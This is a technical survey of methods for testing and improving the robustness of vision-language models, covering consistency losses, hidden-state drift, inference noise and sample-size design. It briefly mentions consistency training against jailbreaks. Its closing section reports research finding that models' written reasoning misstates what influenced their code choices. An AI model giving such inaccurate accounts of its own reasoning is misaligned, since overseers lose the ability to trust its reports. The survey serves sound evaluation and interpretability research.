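Most of the gain in consistency comes from the consensus loss. In a test of LLaVA-NeXT on reworded questions, the consensus loss alone raised consistency from 52.3% to 85.6%. The agreement loss alone raised it to 52.9%, and both together raised it to 90.2%.

These are the results for Qwen2-VL when the method also chooses how many updates to make:

| Change to the input | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
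|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded question | 65.8% | 93.6% | 66.7% | 72.1% |
| Restyled image | 61.7% | 99.1% | 21.1% | 22.6% |
| Object masked | 34.6% | 99.5% | 29.1% | 30.4% |

The method chooses the number of updates that gives the most agreement, and here it adapts the model on the same versions used in the test, so some of the gain in consistency follows from the setup. In a stricter test, Chou and colleagues adapted the model on one set of restyled images and tested it on another. With two updates, consistency still reached 98.1%, but accuracy was 21.3%, almost the same as before adaptation.

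For restyled images, the updates made the model's answers match, but most were still wrong. One of the paper's examples shows a television studio in four styles. Before the updates, one of the four answers was "studio with camera, lights, and chairs". Afterwards, all four described a living room. Voting helps when most of the original answers are right, which may be why the updates helped more with rewording. Some models hardly changed. For example, the consistency of Idefics2 on restyled images stayed at about 66%.

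Like the LoRA study, this one measures only the output. It doesn't show whether the hidden states for the different versions moved closer together.

### Training on the hidden states

Jiang, Chen and colleagues, in *Knowing or Guessing?*, trained the hidden states themselves. Their model was LLaVA-Med, a medical VLM. They averaged its hidden states over the image and question, then pulled the averages for rewordings of a question together and pushed those for other questions apart. Let s⁺ be the cosine similarity between a question and its rewording, and s⁻ its similarity to another question in the same training batch. For each rewording, the loss is:

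−log [exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ))]

The sum covers the other questions, and τ controls how strongly the most similar ones count. The original model answered 63.9% of reworded yes-or-no questions about radiology images correctly. Ordinary training on rewordings raised this to 65.0%, the hidden-state loss alone to 74.6%, and the two together to 81.4%. In the paper's plots, the hidden states for different wordings also lie closer together after training.

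The model could satisfy much of this loss just by telling images apart, because the other questions in the batch will usually concern other images and the averages include the image tokens. It would rarely have to separate "Is there fluid in the left lung?" from the same question about the right lung. *Enhancing Compositional Reasoning in CLIP via Reconstruction and Alignment of Text Descriptions* (2025) uses a similar loss for CLIP's text encoder, again with captions from other examples as the contrast.

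A direct drift penalty has no contrast at all. In its simplest form, the training objective is:

Total loss = task loss + λ |h(x) − h(x′)|²

Here x′ is the edited version of x, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To see what this can erase, suppose a hidden state encodes the butterflies' horizontal position with strength a. The task needs a = 1, and any other value costs (1 − a)². Shifting the picture by t moves the state by at, so the penalty is λa²t². The total is smallest when:

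a = 1 / (1 + λt²)

Training halves the strength of the position signal if λt² is 1 and leaves only a tenth of it if λt² is 9. If no training question asks about position, nothing offsets the penalty, so a falls to zero. The model would then be perfectly stable under shifts but unable to identify which butterfly is on the left. This is the excessive invariance seen in image classifiers.

A model can also lower the penalty without becoming more stable. If every hidden state shrinks to a tenth of its length, the distances shrink too, and later layers can scale the states back up. A cosine penalty ignores length, but a model could still lower it by adding the same large vector to every state, which would make them all point in nearly the same direction. In both cases, control drift would fall along with representation drift, so researchers should report the two together. *AVL-JEPA* (2026), a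 study of models that predict the effects of actions, similarly measures both how far noise moves the predictions and how far apart the predictions for different actions remain.

Researchers have tried directly penalising differences in activations in text-only models. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) trains a model so that its activations for a prompt wrapped in extra text, such as an attempt to get round its safety rules, match those for the plain prompt. Matching activations at every token position led to "divergent behavior", so the method covers only the identical text at the end of the two prompts. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) instead penalises cosine distance between activations inside each layer's feed-forward network, the part that transforms each token separately. Both methods use the plain prompt's activations as the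 target, so they also copy any faults in them. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites evidence that consistency training can worsen unwanted behaviour that a model already has.

For VLMs, the closest example is INFUSE, which Sarker, Sultan and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization*, developed to stop models describing things that aren't in the picture. They mask random parts of each image in 100 different ways and average the resulting features after the connector. If z is the feature vector for the full image, z̄ the average and z_old the vector from one training step earlier, the loss is:

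−log [exp(cos(z, z̄)/τ) / (exp(cos(z, z̄)/τ) + exp(cos(z, z_old)/τ))]

The first term pulls the full image towards the average, and the second pushes it away from its previous position, which is meant to keep the features from collapsing or getting stuck.

Averaging makes z̄ a steadier target, but masking can remove what a question is about. Suppose one coordinate is 1 when a small butterfly is visible and 0 when it is covered. If the masks cover it in 30 of the 100 versions, the average is 0.7. Training the model to match that average on the full image would weaken the signal for the butterfly, even though it is visible there.

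Sarker and colleagues found no such loss in their tests of fine detail. After the full training, Qwen3-VL-8B's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 82.5 to 84.0 on objects' attributes and from 70.8 to 78.0 on relations between objects. The share of objects it mentioned in its descriptions that weren't in the picture fell from 5.9% to 2.9%.

But most of that last gain didn't come from stabilising the features. The first stage of training, which combines the drift loss with a loss that pulls the model's text towards captions corrected by people, lowered the share only to 4.8%. The second stage, which matches images to captions and trains the model to write the correct ones, accounts for the rest. For LLaVA-1.5, the first stage contributed even less, lowering the share from 7.8% to 7.3% before the second brought it to 4.2%. The first stage did make LLaVA-1.6's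 features vary less under edits, so the drift loss worked as intended, but it is less clear how much this helped the answers.

*Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) takes nearly the opposite approach. It trains the image tokens inside the language model to stay close to a strong vision encoder's features, patch by patch, to preserve fine detail. Because the target is different for every image, a model can't meet it by making all its states alike. But the training doesn't require stability under edits, and the states will still change whenever the encoder's features do.

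## How should a robustness test that looks inside the model be built?

Wani and colleagues did not report drift separately for answers that stayed the same, and Zhao and colleagues did not check whether the correct answers they studied failed later. Doing both on the same items could show whether drift predicts failures that the margin does not. The order of the steps matters because the tester has to make several choices before seeing any results.

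### Stating the claim and checking the edits

The tester should start by writing down the claim, including the model, the edits, the kind of question and the result that would count against it. "The model is robust inside" is too vague to test. A testable claim is that, among yes-or-no answers that stay the same under 20 small shifts, those with high drift at layer 24 flip more often under small rotations than those with low drift and the same margin. The tester should then decide how big a difference would matter, because this determines how many items the test needs.

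The next step is to check that the edits preserve the correct answer, because when an edit changes it, a flip may be right. Zhao and colleagues had people judge 120 examples, and 96.7% of the meaning-preserving captions passed, so four failed. With a sample that small, the true failure rate could be as high as about 8%, and many of the flip rates one wants to measure are no larger than that. It would help to have people check every edit that flipped an answer, mixed with an equal number that did not, without telling them which is which. If the bad edits are mostly among the flips, the measured flip rate is too high.

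### Measuring run-to-run noise

Some answers change even when the input does not. Random sampling is the obvious cause, but answers can still vary at temperature zero, where the model always picks the likeliest token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports a test in which Qwen3-235B, an open language model, received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

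This happens because computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users can't see or control. When Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the software so that the order no longer depended on batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. The rewritten software was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate speed test.

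Hardware and number formats can also change a model's replies. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran language models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's replies diverged at some point on over 90% of the problems in a maths benchmark, compared with 2.2% with 32-bit numbers. They recommend using 32-bit numbers for a single run at temperature zero, and otherwise doing many runs with random sampling and reporting error bars.

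Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, looked at how this noise affects probabilities. They ran the same text questions 50 times alongside varying other requests, using models that included Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B. About 90% of the token probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, and only about 1% varied by as much as 5%. The scores behind the probabilities varied by similar amounts throughout, so the difference comes from the conversion of scores into probabilities. With two options, if the gap between their scores changes by a small amount Δg, the probability p changes by about:

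p(1 − p) × Δg

If Δg is 0.1, the probability p moves by 2.5 percentage points when it starts at 50%, but by only 0.1 points when it starts at 99%. Noise therefore mostly affects answers with narrow margins, which are also the answers that small edits are likely to flip.

To separate the effect of the edits from run-to-run noise, the tester can run each unaltered input as many times as there are edited versions of it. If the answer changes in 2% of the repeats and 6% of the edited runs, the edits account for about four percentage points. The number of repeats should match because each extra run gives noise another chance to flip an item, which raises the item flip rate. If each of 27 runs had an independent 0.5% chance of flipping, about 13% of items would flip at least once without any edit. The real figure would be lower, since noise tends to flip the same items, those whose top answers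 are nearly tied. Recording hidden states during the repeats also shows how much they drift when the input stays the same.

The tester should measure noise on the same machine and with the same settings as the main test. Yuan and colleagues found more noise with smaller batches, but Fu and colleagues found more with larger ones, so noise measured on one set-up is a poor estimate of noise on another.

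### Recording margins and testing image use

For every run, the tester should record the answer and the margin, which is the original answer's score minus the score of the highest-scoring alternative. The margin is negative when the answer flips and small but positive when it nearly flips.

Recording probabilities can also reduce the number of items needed. In an example by Miller that *GYROval* (2026) cites, setting the temperature to zero raised the variance of an estimate from 1/12 to 1/4. These are the variances one gets when the probabilities of "yes" are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items, before and after each is replaced with a 0 or a 1 for the likelier answer. A tester who recorded only answers would then need three times as many items to estimate the average equally precisely.

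The tester then removes the image and, separately, swaps it for one with a different correct answer, since a swap that leaves the correct answer the same reveals little. The two tests can give different results. The tester should also break down the results by type of question, because an average can hide large differences. For example, Sadanandan and Behzadan classed 53.8% of one consistency-trained model's PadChest answers as "Dangerous", meaning stable but unchanged without the X-ray. The share was 95.7% for questions about degenerative changes in the spine and zero for questions about infiltrates, which are hazy patches in the lungs.

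Each harmless edit also needs a partner of about the same size that changes the correct answer. In the butterfly example, the harmless edit could cover a patch of leaves, and its partner could cover one butterfly with a patch of background of the same size. If the model still reports two butterflies after each edit, its stability is a fault. Ideally, the meaning-changing edit alters only one thing, but this is hard to do. In the check by Zhao and colleagues, only 88.3% of the examples met this standard.

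### Measuring drift where the answer held

The tester can now measure drift, using only trials in which the answer stayed the same. The tester should take the hidden state from the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, so that differences in how the answer is worded can't add to the drift.

The meaning-changing partner is a more useful control for this drift than an unrelated image, because almost any small edit looks harmless compared with the drift between unrelated images. Suppose covering some leaves moves the state by 5% of the distance to an unrelated photograph, while covering the butterfly the question is about moves it by only 4%. Both changes are small on that scale, but the model is responding more to the leaves than to the butterfly. If an unrelated image is also used, it should at least come with the same question. The repeated runs provide a lower limit,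 since drift no larger than theirs could be noise.

The tester should choose the layer and the distance measure on a separate set of items. Suppose drift has no real connection with later flips, and the tester checks all 36 layers of a model. If the layers were independent, the chance that at least one would look significant at the 5% level would be:

1 − 0.95³⁶ ≈ 84%

Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real chance is lower, but it is still well above 5%. A tester who wants to report several layers can correct for this. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, applies the correction to every comparison, not just those a user wants to report. One of its options is Holm's method, which here would compare the smallest p-value with 0.05/36, the next with 0.05/35, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

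A tester should also choose the cutoff for "high" drift in advance. Zhao and colleagues calculate the share of all items that are correct and have drift above a cutoff, and the share of correct items that have drift above it. They treat both shares as summaries because the values depend on the cutoff. A tester could also check whether the flip rate rises steadily with drift, which doesn't require a cutoff.

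### Confirming the cause

An internal measure can look informative and still be unrelated to the failure. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) inserted a false statement about the image at the start of the written reasoning of ten open VLMs. On questions about natural scenes that they could otherwise answer, the models recovered only 50% of the time, whereas they were 94% accurate when the inserted statement had no content. The models were still attending to the image after the false statement. Steering their attention as they wrote did not solve the problem, but training on examples of recovery taught them to check.

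For drift, the tester can use activation patching to copy the hidden state from the edited run into the original run and measure how much the margin falls. The patch has to be made before the last layer, because patching the last layer just reproduces the edited run's scores. The tester should compare this fall with the falls caused by two other movements of the same length, one random and one taken from another item. If the item's own drift lowers the margin no more than these do, its direction doesn't matter much to the answer.

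The last step is to apply new kinds of edit to the items whose answers stayed the same, using the same layer and cutoff. If the first round used shifts and borders, the second might use rotation and changes in brightness. Slightly different shifts would mostly test whether the model behaves the same way on near-identical inputs.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A tester applies the first round of edits to 1,000 items, and 900 answers stay the same. Of these 900 items, 300 have high drift and 600 have low drift. The tester then applies one new edit to each of the 900. The answer flips for 45 of the high-drift items (15%) and 30 of the low-drift items (5%). The difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 5.6 to 14.4, so drift predicts flips.

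But high-drift items may also have narrower margins, so the tester tries to pair each one with a low-drift item that had almost the same margin in the first round. This works for 200 of the 300 high-drift items. The other 100 have margins so narrow that no low-drift item has a similar one.

| Group | Items | Flips under the new edit | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High drift, paired | 200 | 14 | 7% |
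| Low drift, paired | 200 | 12 | 6% |
| High drift, no partner | 100 | 31 | 31% |
| Low drift, not used | 400 | 18 | 4.5% |

The difference has shrunk from 10 points to one. To find the interval around it, let n be the number of pairs, b the number in which only the high-drift item flipped, and c the number in which only the low-drift item flipped. Then:

Difference = (b − c) / n

Standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

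If both items flipped in one pair, b is 13 and c is 11. The standard error is about 2.4 points, and the 95% interval is −3.8 to 5.8 points. Drift added little predictive value beyond the margin, but the test can't rule out a useful contribution of four or five points. The test also can't show why the 100 unpaired items flipped so often, because there were no low-drift items with equally narrow margins to compare them with.

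Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of pairs needed to detect a difference δ:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ² is the variance of the difference within a pair. The two numbers in brackets correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the two items in a pair flip independently, σ² is 0.07 × 0.93 + 0.06 × 0.94, or about 0.12. Distinguishing 7% from 6% would then take about 9,500 pairs. Since 1,000 items produced 200 pairs, the tester would need nearly 48,000 items.

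A one-point difference would hardly justify the work of recording hidden states, so there is little reason to run a test large enough to detect it. If the tester decided beforehand that only differences of at least five points mattered, telling 11% from 6% would take about 480 pairs, or 2,400 items. With the 200 pairs in the example, the tester could reliably detect only differences of about eight points or more.

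Pairing different items with equal margins probably won't reduce the sample this test needs, though pairing often does in other tests. Kotawala compared language models that had answered the same questions and found that a paired test typically needed less than half as many questions as a standard unpaired formula gives. Pairing helped there because models tend to get the same questions right, whereas different items with equal margins have much less in common. Pairing would likely reduce the sample more in a comparison of one model's flips on the same items before and after consistency training.

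Sample-size calculators can mislead when results are paired. Distinguishing accuracies of 65% and 60% requires 1,028 pairs when the correlation within pairs is 0.3. Multiplying the unpaired-test figure from G*Power, a popular calculator, by one minus the correlation gives 515, because this shortcut leaves out the variance of one of the two results.

The calculation also changes if each item receives several new edits. Ten edits to each of 400 items give 4,000 trials, but flips tend to cluster on the same items, so the trials contain much less information than 4,000 separate items would. *evalci* can calculate standard errors that allow for this. Clustering can also change comparisons between models. When Kotawala allowed for questions coming from the same subject, the benchmark couldn't reliably separate six of the nine neighbouring pairs in a top-ten list, up from four.

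### What each pattern of results permits

In the table below, the image column shows whether the answer changes as it should when the tester swaps in an image with a different correct answer. The conclusions apply to groups of items, and only to the layer and kinds of edit tested.

| Answer after harmless edits | Margin | Drift | Follows the image? | Conclusion permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Stays wide | Low | Yes | The answer depends on the image, and both the answer and the state are stable under these edits. |
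| Same | Stays wide | High | Yes | The movement barely affects this answer. It might still affect another system that reads the same state. |
| Same | Narrows | Low | Yes | The answer is at risk, and drift alone would have missed it. |
| Same | Narrows | High | Yes | The answer is at risk. Drift is useful only if it predicts flips among items with equal margins. |
| Same | Stays wide | Low or high | No | The answer may come from the text or from a fixed preference, so its stability is no evidence of good vision. |
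| Changes | Narrow from the start | Low or high | Yes | The flip may be noise. Repeated runs of the original input can show how likely that is. |
| Changes | Wide at the start | High | Yes | The edit probably caused the flip, and patching can help locate where. |

None of these patterns shows that an answer is correct. A model can follow the image from one picture to another and still misread a third the same way every time.

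### Testing a model without access to its weights

Outside testers can't measure drift or patch activations in a closed model, but they can do most of the other steps. They can edit, remove and swap images through the ordinary developer interface. The margin is the hardest thing for them to obtain.

Some companies provide the probabilities of the chosen token and its main alternatives. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) describes how to get them from Google's Gemini models, but users have since reported losing this option. *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a post on Google's developer forum, includes an error message saying that Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro don't support it. In another post, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a user reports getting the probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from the newer models. *GPT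 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reports a similar error from OpenAI's interface for reasoning models, although GPT-5.1 still gave some probabilities. Testers therefore need to check each model, and may lose access to the probabilities before they can repeat a test.

If the model's probabilities aren't available, the tester can ask the same question many times and count the answers. If 45 of 50 answers are "yes", the probability of "yes" is about 90%, with a 95% interval of roughly 79% to 96%. Counting works poorly when the margin is wide. If an edit lowered the probability from 99.99% to 99%, the margin would halve, but there would still be about a 60% chance that all 50 answers were the same. For a model that reasons before it answers, counting may be better than using the probability of the final word, because the model has usually written its conclusion by then. That probability can be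 close to 100% in every run even if different runs reach different conclusions.

Repeated runs also show how much of a result is noise. *GYROval* notes that Anthropic tells developers identical inputs may give different outputs even at temperature zero. In *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro received the same request five times. Its accuracy averaged 73%, and the best and worst runs were seven percentage points apart. The study reports other results on 43 video clips, and in a set of that size, seven points is three clips. A tester who had edited the videos between two of those runs could easily have mistaken the difference for an effect of the edits.

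An open model can stand in for a closed one only to a limited extent, because models overlap only modestly in which items are stable. The open model can help find difficult items, but we can't draw definite conclusions about the closed model's hidden states from the open model's drift.

### A model's own account of its reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and it is tempting to use this text as a substitute for internal measurements. Researchers at Google DeepMind found in October 2026 that it can be badly wrong about what influenced the model. Tartaglini, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Heart Means Recursion*, asked Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to write a short program that visits every item in a tree-shaped set of data. The program can use recursion, in which a function calls itself, or iteration, which uses a loop. Both are equally valid. The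 researchers added a picture of a coloured shape that had nothing to do with the task and told the model to look at it. They then measured:

Steering effect = share of programs using recursion with the picture − share without it

Claude and GPT-5.4 never used recursion in 20 attempts without a picture, but they used it every time when shown a red heart. Random noise and ordinary photographs had no such effect on either model, so the change didn't come from just adding an image. Replacing the shapes with descriptions such as "an image of a pink heart" also had little effect. Recursive and non-recursive programs are both valid, so a test that only checked whether the code worked would have missed the change.

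The models' written reasoning also often failed to reflect the picture's influence. Without a picture, Gemini used recursion in 40% of its programs, and some of the 288 shapes raised or lowered that share. When a shape changed the share by at least 10 percentage points, 71.5% of Gemini's reasoning texts described the shape as irrelevant. In one case, a cyan spiral raised the use of recursion by 34 percentage points, but the reasoning called the spiral "completely irrelevant" and justified recursion as cleaner and more concise.

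GPT-5.4 tended to make the opposite mistake. When a shape had no effect, 74.7% of its reasoning texts still described the shape as having determined the choice. But when the researchers inserted the picture without mentioning it, none of GPT-5.4's reasoning texts referred to it, even though some shapes raised its use of recursion by up to 50 points. When asked directly whether a shape suggested recursion, the models gave answers that correlated only weakly with the shape's actual effect (0.22 to 0.31).

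The 71.5% for Gemini is probably too high. With 20 programs per shape and a starting rate of 40%, a difference of two programs is enough to count as an effect, and a shape with no influence would produce one by chance about half the time. So some of the dismissals were probably accurate. Chance is a much weaker explanation for GPT-5.4, which never used recursion without a picture. Tartaglini and colleagues found these effects by changing the picture and counting the programs, which a tester can do with any closed model.
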